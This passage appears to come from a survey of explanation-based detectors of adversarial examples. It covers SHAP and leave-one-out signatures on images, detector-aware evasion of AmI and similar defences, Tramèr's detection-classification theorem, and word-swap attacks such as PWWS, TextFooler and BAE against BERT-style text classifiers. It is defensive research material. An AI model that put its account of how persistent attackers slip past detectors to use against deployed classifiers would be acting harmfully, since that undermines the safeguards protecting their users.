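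In the thesis, Lin also combined the critical neurons of many images into a graph that shows which neurons usually matter for a decision, and used it to choose the best layer for a single-layer detector. All of Lin's detectors could also recognise attacks that were not in their training data. A journal accepted a further version of the work, *Effective Adversarial Example Detection with DeepSHAP Summary* (Lin and Yu, 2025), in February 2025.

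Klawikowska, Mikołajczyk and Grochowski kept the idea of a signature but replaced SHAP with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older attribution method. In *Explainable AI for Inspecting Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, they applied LRP to the last layer of a network that distinguished cats from dogs. Lundberg and Lee describe LRP as equivalent to the method DeepSHAP is based on, with every baseline activation set to zero. In the two-neuron example, a baseline of zero would give values of 6 and 0 instead of 4 and 1, so the second neuron would appear to have no effect.

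Klawikowska and colleagues also compressed their signatures to two dimensions, but attacked images didn't form a separate cluster. The images that FGSM could get misclassified mostly came from the region where clean cats and dogs overlapped. This may be because a last layer that separates only two classes can't produce many unusual patterns. The researchers call their results qualitative and report no detection rates, so the study is not a replication of Fidel and colleagues' detector.

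A signature-based detector does not necessarily need attacked images for training. Fidel and colleagues thought their good transfer results would make a less supervised version possible. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (2025) describes such a detector for network traffic, using an autoencoder trained only on the SHAP values of clean inputs. Researchers have also used SHAP values to detect attacks on text.

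### Smaller values on attacked photographs

*Explaining Away Attacks Against Neural Networks* (Saito and Wang, 2019) combines SHAP with integrated gradients to give a value to every pixel of ImageNet photographs classified by Inception-V3. Across 1,000 test images, the absolute values were smaller for attacked images than for clean ones. The researchers suggest that the network has too little "evidence" for its decisions on attacked images.

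They then trained two simple detectors on the SHAP values from 10,000 pairs of clean and attacked images, keeping 20% for testing. Logistic regression was right about 99% of the time, and a random forest 99.8% to 99.9% of the time. These are among the best results for any detector on ImageNet, but the test was easy. All the attacks were versions of BIM, and each detector was tested on the same attack it was trained on. The step size was 0.1, and the published formula for the attack puts no limit on the total change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a single step is about 25/255, three times the total change of 8/255 commonly allowed in other work.

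It is also unclear whether the detectors used the smaller size of the values. Logistic regression only adds up weighted inputs, so it can measure overall size from absolute values but not from a mix of positive and negative ones. Saito and Wang don't specify which they used.

Efficiency also makes the "evidence" explanation doubtful. In the paper's example pair, the classifier assigned a probability of 99.00% to "African elephant" for the clean photograph and 99.21% to "ping-pong ball" for the attacked one. If the SHAP values explain probabilities, and both classes have a probability near zero on the baseline, the values must add up to about 0.99 for each image. The attacked image can then have smaller absolute values only if its positive and negative values cancel less, which would mean that it has less evidence against its label but about the same net evidence for it.

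Another possibility, if the values explain raw scores, is that the attacked image's values are smaller simply because its winning score was lower. A class can reach 99% probability with a high score or a much lower one, because softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between scores.

A similar pattern appears in radio signals. *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025) reports Shapley values for 128 points of each signal under PGD attacks of increasing strength. As the attack grew stronger, the values fell and more of them became negative. If these values explain the score of the correct class, the efficiency property of Shapley values alone accounts for the fall, because the attack lowers that score and the values must add up to it. A detector couldn't use the fall directly, because the correct class is unknown when it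 runs.

### How values can be smaller and more spread out

Yang and colleagues found that leave-one-out scores spread more widely on attacked images, which seems to conflict with smaller SHAP values. But ML-LOO's interquartile range ignores extreme scores, while Saito and Wang looked at absolute size, to which a few extreme pixels can contribute a lot. Both findings can hold even for the same set of values. Take eight pixels whose values add up to 0.90 both before and after an attack:

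- Clean: −0.30, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.20, 1.00
- Attacked: 0, 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20

The average absolute value falls from 0.19 to 0.11. With the second and sixth values as the quartiles, the interquartile range rises from 0 to 0.20. The attack has replaced one dominant pixel with several moderately important ones. Bhusal and colleagues likewise saw more widely spread attributions in attacked ImageNet photographs.

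A leave-one-out score measures how much the model's output changes when one pixel is removed from the finished image, so it is sensitive to how close that image is to the border between classes. Integrated gradients instead average over the whole path from the baseline to the image, and most of that path may be far from the border. This may be why the spread of integrated gradients was the weaker signal in Yang and colleagues' tests.

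Differences in the attacks may matter just as much. Saito and Wang's BIM attacks could reach very high confidence, as with the ping-pong ball. High confidence shrinks leave-one-out scores at the output, so those scores might have been small on their images too. The baselines also differed, since ML-LOO masks pixels with black while SHAP can average over a background set. ML-LOO was tested on small images, whereas Saito and Wang used large photographs. Separating these explanations would require testing both measurements on the same attacked images.

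Su, Yang and colleagues describe a later detector, EXPLAINER, in *Explanation-based Adversarial Detection with Noise Reduction*. It uses the entropy of an attribution map, which avoids choosing between large and small values. EXPLAINER computes the map, removes noise from the image, and computes the map again. If the entropy falls, it accepts the image as clean; otherwise, it flags the image. The researchers generated maps with SHAP and several related methods. In a comparison of three methods, maps from integrated gradients and DeepLIFT (the parent method of DeepSHAP) differed significantly in entropy between clean and attacked images. The researchers didn't claim the same for the third method, the plain gradient.

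EXPLAINER detected 98.8% to 99.9% of attacked MNIST images across five attacks, with similar rates on ImageNet. On the L0 version of C&W it caught 99.8%, compared with 91.0% for feature squeezing. However, Su and colleagues describe the false positive rate as low without giving a figure, so we can't tell from these rates which detector is better.

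## When the attacker knows the detector

Almost all the detection rates so far come from tests against attackers who didn't know the detector existed. Such an attacker looks for a small change that makes the classifier wrong, without trying to avoid detection. A high detection rate shows that ordinary attacks can usually be detected, but not that every attack can be.

Suppose 1,000 slightly different versions of a photograph all fool a classifier, and 990 of them produce unusual activations. A detector that flags unusual activations would catch 99% of randomly chosen versions, but an attacker who knows the detector needs only one of the ten it misses.

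### Results from detector-aware tests

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, found that an attacker could evade each of ten detectors by targeting it specifically. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented thirteen newer defences, including one designed to deny attackers useful gradients. The designers of nearly all thirteen had already tried attacks tailored to their own defence, as ML-LOO's designers did with their detector.

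In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked activation-based detectors with full knowledge of each detector's score and an L∞ budget of 8/255. They used CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10 (photographs with relatively few labelled examples). In the table, "missed" is the share of successful attacks that the detector accepted as clean, with its threshold set to flag about 5% of clean images.

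| Detector | CIFAR-10, AUC | CIFAR-10, missed | SVHN, AUC | SVHN, missed | STL-10, AUC | STL-10, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Mahalanobis distance | 0.006 | 100% | 0.162 | 97% | 0.118 | 99.7% |
| Logistic regression on activations | 0.030 | 98% | 0.083 | 98.6% | 0.370 | 100% |
| Verifier | 0.791 | 57% | 0.808 | 57% | 0.799 | 51% |

An AUC near 0 means that nearly every attacked image scored as cleaner than nearly every clean one. The first detector is simpler than the one Lee and colleagues built because it ignores correlations between neurons, so the result doesn't directly test their method. But it does show that an AUC above 0.95 against ordinary attacks guarantees little against an attacker who knows the detector.

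Vashagh and Razavi-Far designed the verifier themselves. It starts as a copy of the classifier and learns to recover the original label from attacked images, including images made to mislead the verifier. It flags an image if it gives low probability to the class the classifier predicted. Almost all of its success comes from training on the images made to mislead it. In one run on CIFAR-10, leaving out that training cut the AUC from 0.817 to 0.010.

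The verifier does not use activations or attributions once it is deployed. Vashagh and Razavi-Far used activation patterns to choose harder training examples, which helped the verifier label clean images correctly, but a version trained without this guidance had a higher AUC on CIFAR-10 (0.832).

The verifier missed 96% of CIFAR-10 images altered by an L2 attack. It had been trained only on L∞ attacks, but the L2 budget of 3.0 was also larger, equal to about 14/255 per colour value if spread evenly over the image. The change of norm may therefore not explain the whole drop in detection.

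Detector-aware testing is becoming routine. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) used four detector-aware attacks to evaluate a method for moving an activation-based detector from one classifier to another. Overall, the adapted detectors had a higher AUC than detectors trained from scratch on the new classifier, though training from scratch remained competitive when data were very scarce.

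### The dispute over AmI

*Attacks Meet Interpretability* (Tao, Ma and colleagues, 2018) presents AmI, a detector of adversarial images for face recognition. AmI is based on the idea that a network recognises a clean face by features that people also use, such as the eyes and nose, while an attack works through neurons that don't correspond to such features.

To find the neurons tied to a nose, they paste other people's noses into a photograph and note which neurons change a lot. They then paste the original nose into other faces and note which neurons hardly change. Neurons on both lists are "witnesses" for the nose. In VGG-Face, a widely used face recogniser, each facial feature had fewer than 20 witnesses per layer, out of 64 to 4,096 neurons.

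AmI runs every image through the original network and through a second version with stronger witnesses and weaker activations in many other neurons. If the two versions name different people, AmI flags the image. It multiplies the activation of each witness by

1.15 + (1 − exp(−z/β)),

where z is the activation's height above a minimum, in standard deviations, and β is a setting that Tao and colleagues give as 60. For z = 3, the multiplier is 1.20 with β = 60 and 1.60 with β = 5. A smaller β therefore alters the network more, which makes disagreement more likely on any image.

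Tao and colleagues tested seven kinds of attack, including printed patches and glasses as well as FGSM, BIM and C&W. Their detector, AmI, caught 94% of attacked images on average and wrongly flagged 9.91% of clean ones. It wrongly flagged 8.97% of 1,000 clean photographs from a separate collection.

In *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, Carlini (2019) concluded that AmI is not robust. Carlini attacked only the original network and reported that AmI detected 0% of the resulting adversarial images, which is lower than its false positive rate on clean images. The changes to the images stayed within an L∞ limit of 0.01, about a third of the limit in most other work.

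Carlini got this 0% by allowing repeated attempts and counting the ones that got through, so it does not measure how many attacked images AmI would catch on a first attempt. The median number of attempts needed was 25. If every attempt had the same chance of success, about 3% would have succeeded and AmI would have rejected about 97% of individual images, which is compatible with the detection rates that Tao and colleagues reported.

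Tao and colleagues measured how often AmI catches an attacked image, while Carlini measured whether a persistent attacker can eventually get one past it. The second measurement matters more for security, especially if the attacker can run a copy of the detector in private. Carlini describes the attack as oblivious to the defence, but someone still has to learn whether AmI flagged each image to know which attempt worked. Carlini's result also covers only untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong name, so it doesn't show how easily an attacker could impersonate a particular person.

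Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, reran both sides' experiments. With β = 60, they reproduced Carlini's 0% detection rate, but not Tao and colleagues' results. AmI caught 19% and 40% of images in two versions of the patch attack, compared with the published 97% and 98%. They matched the published rates exactly by choosing a different β for each attack, between 8 and 19, and concluded that Tao and colleagues had done the same.

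The failure to reproduce the results is a serious problem for AmI. The exact matches are weaker evidence, because adjusting β separately for each attack can produce many different rates. Tao and colleagues give a single value of β and say they chose it using 100 clean images. In any case, someone using AmI couldn't pick a new β for each attack without knowing which attack was coming.

Ma, Ye and Mehnaz also defended AmI against Carlini, objecting that his evaluation counted only missed attacks. They showed that β = 5 caught all four images that had evaded AmI at β = 60. Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, built on this work and reported the same 100% detection on three images. These images had evaded the old setting, so catching them doesn't show how AmI would perform against an attacker who knew about the new one.

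Ma and Ye's larger test shows the cost of the new setting. They made 6,705 images with the C&W attack, most of which failed to fool the face recogniser:

| Face recogniser's answer | AmI's verdict | β = 60 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepted | 4,241 | 437 |
| Right | Flagged | 10 | 4,948 |
| Wrong | Accepted | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong | Flagged | 10 | 1,320 |
| Total | | 4,264 | 6,705 |

With β = 5, AmI caught all 1,320 images that fooled the recogniser, but it also flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 (92%) that the recogniser still labelled correctly. Ma and Ye count these as false positives. They are failed attacks, so the rate on clean images could differ. Still, a detector that flags nearly every image will also catch nearly every attack. The two columns also aren't a fair comparison, because the first covers fewer images and includes only 13 that fooled the recogniser.

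The complaint about missing false alarms therefore counts against Ma and Ye, who made it. They also direct it at Tao and colleagues, whose test set they say contained only attacked images, but the 2018 paper gives false positive rates for two collections of clean photographs. Carlini cited one of these rates. Ma and Ye also found that AmI's performance varies with the operating system and software framework, but they used at most six images in each environment.

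No one has shown a setting at which AmI works. At β = 60 a persistent attacker can get past the detector, and at β = 5 it rejected most correctly recognised faces in the only large test.

### Tramèr's theorem

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone with a robust detector could also build a robust classifier, though a very slow one. This is a more general reason to doubt very strong claims about detection.

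Here a detector is a classifier that can either name a class or reject the input. It is robust on a clean image x, up to distance e, if two conditions hold:

- It accepts x itself and labels it correctly.
- For every image within distance e of x, it either gives the correct label or rejects the image.

The slow classifier runs the detector on an image x̂, which may be an attacked version of x. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier returns the detector's label. Otherwise it searches all images within e/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label.

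To see why this works, suppose that the attacker has moved x by at most e/2. The search must find something, because x itself is within range and the detector accepts it. It may find some other image x′ first, but the triangle inequality gives

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ e/2 + e/2 = e.

So x′ is still within the distance where the detector never accepts a wrong label. Since the detector accepted x′, the label of x′ must be correct. The slow classifier therefore correctly labels every attacked version of x within a distance of e/2.

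A number line shows why the distance halves. Put the clean image at 0 and let e = 4. Suppose the detector labels everything between −1 and 1 correctly, rejects everything else up to a distance of 4, and accepts wrong labels beyond that. If an attack moves the image to 2, the search covers 0 to 4, where every image the detector accepts has the correct label. If the attack moves the image to 3, the search covers 1 to 5 and might return the wrong label of an image between 4 and 5.

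Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust up to e/2 gives a slow detector robust up to e. Robust detection and robust classification are therefore equally hard, apart from a factor of two in distance and the time needed for the search.

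This makes it possible to check a detector's results against the much better-tested results for robust classifiers. For each detector, Tramèr subtracted the false positive rate, the rate of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error from 100%, which gave a lower limit on the accuracy implied by the detector's figures. The table compares some of these limits with the accuracy of the best robust classifiers available to Tramèr, tested at half the distance.

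| Detector | Images | Norm and budget | Implied accuracy, at least | Robust classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density and uncertainty | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| LID | MNIST | L2, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Attribution-based detector by Jha and others | ImageNet | L∞, 2/255 | 30% | 55% |

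The results for 12 of the 14 detectors that Tramèr checked implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. None of the 12 papers claimed such a breakthrough. More likely, most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, or against detector-aware attacks that were too weak.

The detector by Jha and others was one of the two exceptions. The other, published by Roth and colleagues in 2019, was among the thirteen defences circumvented in 2020, so a detector can pass the check and still fail in practice. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier also passes. On CIFAR-10, its error rates imply an accuracy of at least 30% at 8/255, well below the 79% that Tramèr gives for the best robust classifier at 4/255.

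The theorem is consistent with the detection rates measured against particular attacks, because a detector based on Mahalanobis distance can catch most ordinary C&W images without being robust to every change of the same size. Readers can't apply the check to a paper that gives only an AUC, because it requires a false positive rate and the rate of missed attacks at the same threshold.

The theorem also requires a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality. Adversarial patches are usually measured by the number of neighbouring pixels they cover, which does not satisfy this inequality, so the theorem does not directly apply to the patches and printed glasses in Tao and colleagues' tests.

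The constructed classifier has to search every image within a given distance, which is infeasible for a deep network, so a practical detector could exist even if no practical classifier does. Tramèr doubts that computing time is the main obstacle to robust classification, since existing methods already reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images but fail on new ones. This suggests a shortage of training data, and the constructed classifier needs no more training data than the detector it uses.

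Results with mathematical guarantees closely match the predicted factor of two. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a separately designed detector reached 37% at 8/255. At twice those distances, the classifier's figure was 33% and the detector's was 32%.

In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) later constructed a task where a defender who computes more after seeing the input can resist attacks that defeat every fixed model trained with the same resources. But the proof relies on cryptographic assumptions, and the task is generative, meaning an input can have many valid answers. The result doesn't show that the same advantage exists for labelling photographs.

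The theorem can also guide the design of defences. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) applies it to learners that can reject inputs and also use the test inputs while learning. In theory, learners with both abilities need less data to become robust, and the paper turns this result into a practical algorithm.

### Signals that cannot be differentiated

Many attacks follow gradients, so a detector whose score has no gradient might seem safe. Fidel and colleagues expected attacks on their Shapley detector to be difficult for this reason. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks Using Random Forests* (2019) goes further, stating that white-box attacks fail against a classifier whose last layers are replaced by random forests, because the forests have no gradients.

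The premise is wrong for Shapley values, because an exact Shapley value is a weighted average of differences between model outputs and so has a gradient wherever those outputs do. If the signature consists of Shapley values for raw class scores in the last layer, each value's gradient with respect to its neuron's activation is that neuron's weight for the class.

DeepSHAP's ratios also have slopes, although software for computing SHAP values may not supply them. For a ReLU neuron with a baseline input of −1 and a positive input a, the ratio is a/(a + 1). At a = 3, the ratio is ¾ and its slope is 1/16.

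Other detectors do contain steps without a useful gradient. RAID uses the votes of decision trees, and Lin and Yu's bitmap contains only ones and zeros. Katzir and Elovici use nearest-neighbour labels, which stay the same under most tiny changes and then switch abruptly. They call hiding gradients a "mandatory requirement" for a defence but accept that it isn't sufficient.

Their concession matters because a missing gradient changes how an attacker searches for an evading image, but not whether one exists. The Boundary Attack needs only predicted labels. Carlini evaded AmI without using gradients from the detector, and the defence designed to deny attackers useful gradients was among those that failed in 2020.

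Tramèr's proof doesn't use gradients. It considers only whether the detector accepts or rejects each image, so it applies equally to detectors built on decision trees, nearest neighbours or Shapley values. If a gradient-based attack fails against a detector without gradients, there may be no evading image within the budget, or the attack may have missed one. Only tests with attacks that don't depend on gradients can begin to separate these two explanations.

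## The signals on text

Attackers have to swap whole words in a text, because a word can't be shifted slightly along a gradient the way a pixel's brightness can move from 0.50 to 0.51. In an example from *Interpretability and Transparency-Driven Detection and Transformation of Textual Adversarial Examples (IT-DT)* (Sabir, Babar and Abuadbba, 2023), changing "The Fish N Chips are excellent" to "The Fish N Chips are first-class" made a classifier of restaurant reviews switch from positive to negative.

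Most experiments use attacks that swap words until the predicted label changes. PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) picks words by how much the output changes both when a synonym replaces them and when they are marked as unknown. TextFooler replaces the most important words first. BAE uses the language model BERT to suggest replacements that fit the context, and IGA evolves altered sentences by mutation and selection. DeepWordBug misspells words instead of swapping them.

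### What changes when pixels become words

An attack on an image can change every pixel a little, but an attack on a text makes a few large changes. A text detector therefore needs a statistic that includes extreme scores. ML-LOO's interquartile range leaves them out, so it could miss two replaced words in a 160-word review.

Swapping a word can also change what a text means, while a pixel change of 8/255 rarely changes what a photograph shows. Yin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ADDMU*, asked people to relabel attacked movie reviews. For the BAE attack on SST-2, a set of short reviews, people thought that 60% of the attacks the paper's detector missed had reversed the sentiment, compared with 14% of those it caught. In one missed attack, "bright" had become "bad", so the classifier's new answer was correct and the detector had no error to find.

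Texts also vary in length. In Sabir and colleagues' data, the median is 16 words for SST-2 and 161 for IMDb, a set of longer movie reviews. A detector with a fixed number of inputs therefore has to cut, pad, sort or summarise the word scores. A word's position means little too, because any word can appear there, whereas each position in a list of a classifier's activations always refers to the same neuron.

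Finally, text has no natural blank to put in place of a word. Black pixels occur in ordinary photographs, but deleting a word can break a sentence's grammar. Researchers replace the word with a marker for unknown or hidden words, or with a vector of zeros. The classifier may have seen few such texts in training, so part of its reaction may be to the replacement itself.

Masking is easier on text than on images, because a typical IMDb review takes about 160 passes through the classifier, one for each word, compared with 1,024 for the pixels of a CIFAR-10 image.

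### Masking one word at a time

Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, built a detector from the classifier's reaction to each missing word:

1. Run the text through the classifier and note the predicted class c.
2. Replace one word with the unknown-word marker and run the text again. Record how far c is ahead of its nearest rival in raw score. Repeat for every word.
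3. Sort these numbers and add zeros to reach a fixed length.
4. Give the list to a set of decision trees trained on clean and attacked texts.

With x₍ᵢ₎ for the text without word i, the recorded number is

WDR(i) = Z_c(x₍ᵢ₎) − max over j ≠ c of Z_j(x₍ᵢ₎).

WDR stands for word-level differential reaction. A negative value means that the predicted class loses its lead when the word is missing.

WDR is almost the same as a leave-one-out score. If L(x) is the lead of class c on the full text, the leave-one-out score of word i, measured on the lead, is L(x) − L(x₍ᵢ₎), and WDR(i) is L(x₍ᵢ₎). Within one text, the two scores rank the words in exactly opposite order. WDR also keeps information about the classifier's confidence, and because it uses raw scores, it avoids the flattening that softmax causes in ML-LOO's scores at the output.

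Suppose that the restaurant classifier reacts to the two fish and chips reviews as follows (the scores are invented):

| Masked word | Lead of "positive", clean review | Lead of "negative", attacked review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Fish | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| Chips | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Excellent / first-class | 1.0 | −1.0 |

The result in the last row follows from the masking. Masking the swapped word makes the two reviews identical, so the classifier gives them the same scores. With two classes and one swapped word, the swapped word's WDR is always the exact opposite of the original word's. The attack produces a negative value whenever the clean text would keep its label without the original word.

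In a real example from Mosca and colleagues, an attack changed "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly" in a negative movie review. Masking "worst" in the original left a lead of 3.43, and masking "tough" in the attacked version left a lead of −3.64. The two values are similar in size but opposite in sign, even though the attack also changed a second word.

By the same reasoning, we should expect trouble with short texts. If the model had leaned negative by 1 on "The Fish N Chips are" with the last word masked, the clean review's value would have been negative and the attacked review's positive. A detector that treats negative values as suspicious would then misclassify both.

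Mosca and colleagues trained one detector on 3,000 IMDb reviews, half of them attacked with PWWS, and tested it in other settings without retraining. The target model was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are attacked) with the true positive rate. They average F1 over the clean and attacked classes, so random guessing scores about 50 on their balanced test sets.

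The baseline is a word-frequency detector that Maximilian Mozes and colleagues published in 2021. It replaces rare words with common synonyms and flags the text if the classifier's confidence changes a lot. Rotten Tomatoes is another set of short movie reviews, and AG News is a set of news articles labeled with one of four topics.

| Change from training | Test | WDR, F1 | WDR, attacks caught | Word frequency, F1 |
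|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DistilBERT, IMDb, PWWS | 92.1 | 94.2% | 89.5 |
| Classifier | BERT | 92.4 | 92.5% | 89.8 |
| Classifier | LSTM, an older sequence network | 84.1 | 86.8% | 80.0 |
| Data | AG News | 93.1 | 96.1% | 89.5 |
| Data | Rotten Tomatoes | 74.1 | 85.1% | 78.9 |
| Attack | TextFooler | 94.2 | 97.3% | 86.0 |
| Attack | IGA | 88.5 | 95.5% | 83.8 |
| Attack | BAE | 88.0 | 96.3% | 65.6 |
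| Data and attack | Rotten Tomatoes, BAE | 68.5 | 82.2% | 29.4 |

This is better transfer than most image detectors achieved, and it includes transfer between classifiers, which isn't possible for detectors tied to individual neurons. The word-frequency detector is competitive on PWWS but fails against BAE, whose replacements fit the context.

The detector's main weakness is false alarms. In one test on IMDb, it caught 95.2% of attacked reviews but also flagged 10.5% of clean ones. Judging from the published figures, it flagged more than a third of clean reviews on Rotten Tomatoes, as expected from the reasoning about short texts.

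The figures for BAE on IMDb imply a false positive rate of about 20%, twice the rate with PWWS, although the clean reviews come from the same dataset. A likely reason is that each test set pairs attacked reviews with their originals. If BAE succeeds mainly on reviews the classifier was already unsure about, removing a word from their originals will also change the classifier's output a lot.

### Shapley values for words

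In *Detecting Word-Level Adversarial Text Attacks via SHapley Additive exPlanations* (2022), Huber, Kühn and colleagues adapt Fidel and colleagues' SHAP signatures to text. They cut or pad each text to 100 words, use DeepSHAP to compute every word's contribution to every class, and train a small classifier on the resulting signatures. Each signature has 200 numbers for a two-class task and 400 for AG News.

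Fidel and colleagues computed Shapley values for neurons one layer below the output, where the values may add no information beyond the activations. This is less of a concern for text, because a word's Shapley value depends on the whole classifier and so contains information that the word alone does not.

The target was a bidirectional LSTM, and PWWS was the only attack. The best F1 scores were 0.96 on IMDb, 0.94 on Yelp reviews, 0.91 on AG News and 0.77 on SST-2, where the reviews are short. The published scores for the word-frequency detector were 0.77 on IMDb and 0.63 on SST-2. When Huber and colleagues compressed the AG News signatures to two dimensions, they saw a cluster for each topic and another containing most of the attacked texts, much as Fidel and colleagues had seen with images.

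A linear detector scored 0.67 on AG News, while nonlinear ones reached 0.90 or more. This may be because a linear detector gives each position a fixed weight, but an attack can change the text at any position. Mosca and colleagues avoid this problem by sorting the detector's input values.

Position may also explain why the SHAP detector transferred poorly. The detector trained on IMDb scored 0.56 on SST-2, and the one trained on SST-2 scored 0.42 on IMDb, which is worse than guessing. The one trained on Yelp did better, with 0.71 on IMDb and 0.66 on SST-2, even though the Yelp dataset had only 940 signatures. The researchers didn't test other attacks or transformer classifiers such as BERT.

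### Gradient and attention maps

*TextShield* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses four kinds of saliency: the plain gradient, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, and guided backpropagation, which keeps only positive gradients. For integrated gradients, the baseline replaces the word with a vector of zeros. Each method gives every word a score, and a separate LSTM processes each method's scores in word order. A final layer combines the four results.

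TextShield also tries to repair the text. If R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest gradient scores in a flagged text, it replaces every word whose score is above

R_min + β (R_max − R_min)

with that word's most common synonym, and then classifies the text again. A setting of β = 0.4 worked best. On IMDb, TextFooler had cut BERT's accuracy to 28.0%, and TextShield raised it to 86.5%. The cost was a fall from 92.3% to 88.3% on clean reviews, since false alarms lead to needless replacements.

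In their main tests, Shen and colleagues left the tested attack out of the training data. Across four attacks and three datasets, their detector, TextShield, had F1 scores from 89.9 to 97.5 and always beat the scores they list for WDR. They say those scores come from Mosca and colleagues' paper, but some don't match it. For BERT under PWWS, they list 90.1 on AG News and 89.2 on IMDb, while Mosca and colleagues published 92.5 and 92.4. TextShield's 92.2 and 92.7 are no real improvement on the published figures, although WDR had trained on PWWS and TextShield had not.

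Sabir and colleagues designed a detector for transformers, which they later renamed Alert-ME. They considered SHAP too slow for models of this size, so they compute one map of how much attention each word receives and another of how strongly the output depends on that attention. They reduce each map to summary statistics such as its mean, variance and entropy, so texts of any length yield the same number of features. They add the same statistics for word frequency and train decision trees on all these statistics.

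The spread of the maps was a strong signal by itself. On a log scale, the spread of the gradient map differed between attacked and clean test texts by 1.5 to 4.1 standard deviations, depending on the dataset and model. For the attention map, the difference was 1.3 to 2.3 standard deviations.

The full detector flagged 0.6% to 7.6% of clean texts. Its published "false negative rates" equal one minus the average accuracy on clean and attacked texts, so they don't measure the share of attacks missed. For BERT on AG News, the published rate is 9.8%, but the detector missed about 19% of attacks, as calculated from its average accuracy of 90.2% and false positive rate of 0.9%. For BERT on IMDb, the same calculation gives about 4.4%, compared with the published 4.7%.

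Sabir and colleagues report 87% accuracy on A2T, an attack absent from the training data. This figure measures the whole system, including its attempt to repair the text, rather than detection alone. A wrong final label counts as a success if the system referred the text to a person.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, measure how far the text's internal representation moves when a word is masked. They average the last-layer activations over all words to get a vector e, mask word k to get eₖ, and compute

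sₖ = 1 − (e · eₖ) / (‖e‖ ‖eₖ‖),

which is 0 if the direction of the vector doesn't change. They do this for the 20 words with the largest gradients, then give the movements and the gradient scores to an LSTM.

They tested TextFooler, DeepWordBug and BERT-Attack (another attack that takes its replacements from BERT) on three datasets and two newer transformers, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Accuracy averaged 88.5% over the 18 combinations but ranged from 75.5% to 96.8%.

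Tuck and Verma also provide a rare independent test of TextShield, which they had to rebuild because the original code wasn't available. Against TextFooler on IMDb, their version was 87.0% accurate with RoBERTa and 75.6% with DeBERTa, while Shen and colleagues had reported an F1 of 96.6 with BERT. The different classifiers, or differences between the rebuilt version and the original, could explain some of the gap.

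GPS transferred well between the two review datasets, with F1 scores of 0.855 and 0.878. It scored 0.827 when moved from RoBERTa to DeBERTa and 0.880 in the reverse direction. When trained on TextFooler and tested on BERT-Attack, it scored 0.839. But when a detector was trained on DeepWordBug's misspellings, its score fell from 0.943 on that attack to 0.649 on BERT-Attack. Image detectors trained on obvious attacks also failed on subtle ones.

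The detectors need similar amounts of data, except where researchers simply used more:

| Detector | How it handles length | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Mosca and colleagues | Sorts the reactions and adds zeros | 2,400 or 3,000 texts |
| Huber and colleagues | Cuts or pads to 100 words | About 750 to 80,000 texts |
| Shen and colleagues | Cuts or pads to 128 word pieces | 5,600 texts for a two-class task |
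| Sabir and colleagues | Uses summary statistics | Drawn from 5,445 to 30,086 attacked texts, plus clean ones |
| Tuck and Verma | Uses a network that accepts any length | 5,000 texts, some kept for validation |

Huber and colleagues' detectors stopped improving at about 3,000 to 4,000 examples. TextShield gained little from more than 2,000 attacked texts per class.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, object to using word importance to find suspicious words. An attacker chooses words that matter for the correct label, but a defender sees only the wrong label and can compute importance only for that one. Their detector instead uses a language model already trained to spot replaced words. It masks the most suspicious words together and flags the text if the classifier's confidence changes enough. The method needs two queries to the classifier and no attacked texts for training,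 though its threshold comes from a validation set. Zhu and colleagues report that it located altered words better than gradients did and outperformed earlier detectors.

Importance for the wrong label can still be useful, though the objection is plausible. A swapped word often supports the wrong label strongly, as "tough" did. On Yelp reviews with one to six altered words, Tuck and Verma found more than 80% of those words among the 20 with the largest gradients. RTD-Guard also keeps the older signal, since its final score is still the effect of masking words and only the way it chooses those words is new.

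### Influential words or unstable answers

Detectors of adversarial text could work because attacks replace the most influential words, or because attacked texts lie close to the border between classes, where any change has a large effect. Only the second explanation carries over directly from images.

There is good evidence for the first. PWWS chooses which words to replace partly by how the output changes when each word is replaced with an unknown token, which is almost exactly what WDR measures. Mosca and colleagues applied SHAP to their own detector and found that the first three numbers in the sorted list mattered most. They note that an attack usually needs to swap only two or three words.

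But the signal doesn't depend on the attacker ranking words this way. If swapping one word flips the label, that word must be influential, however the attacker found it. WDR also worked against IGA, which relies on mutation. The closest parallel among image attacks is one that changes a few pixels, such as JSMA, rather than PGD.

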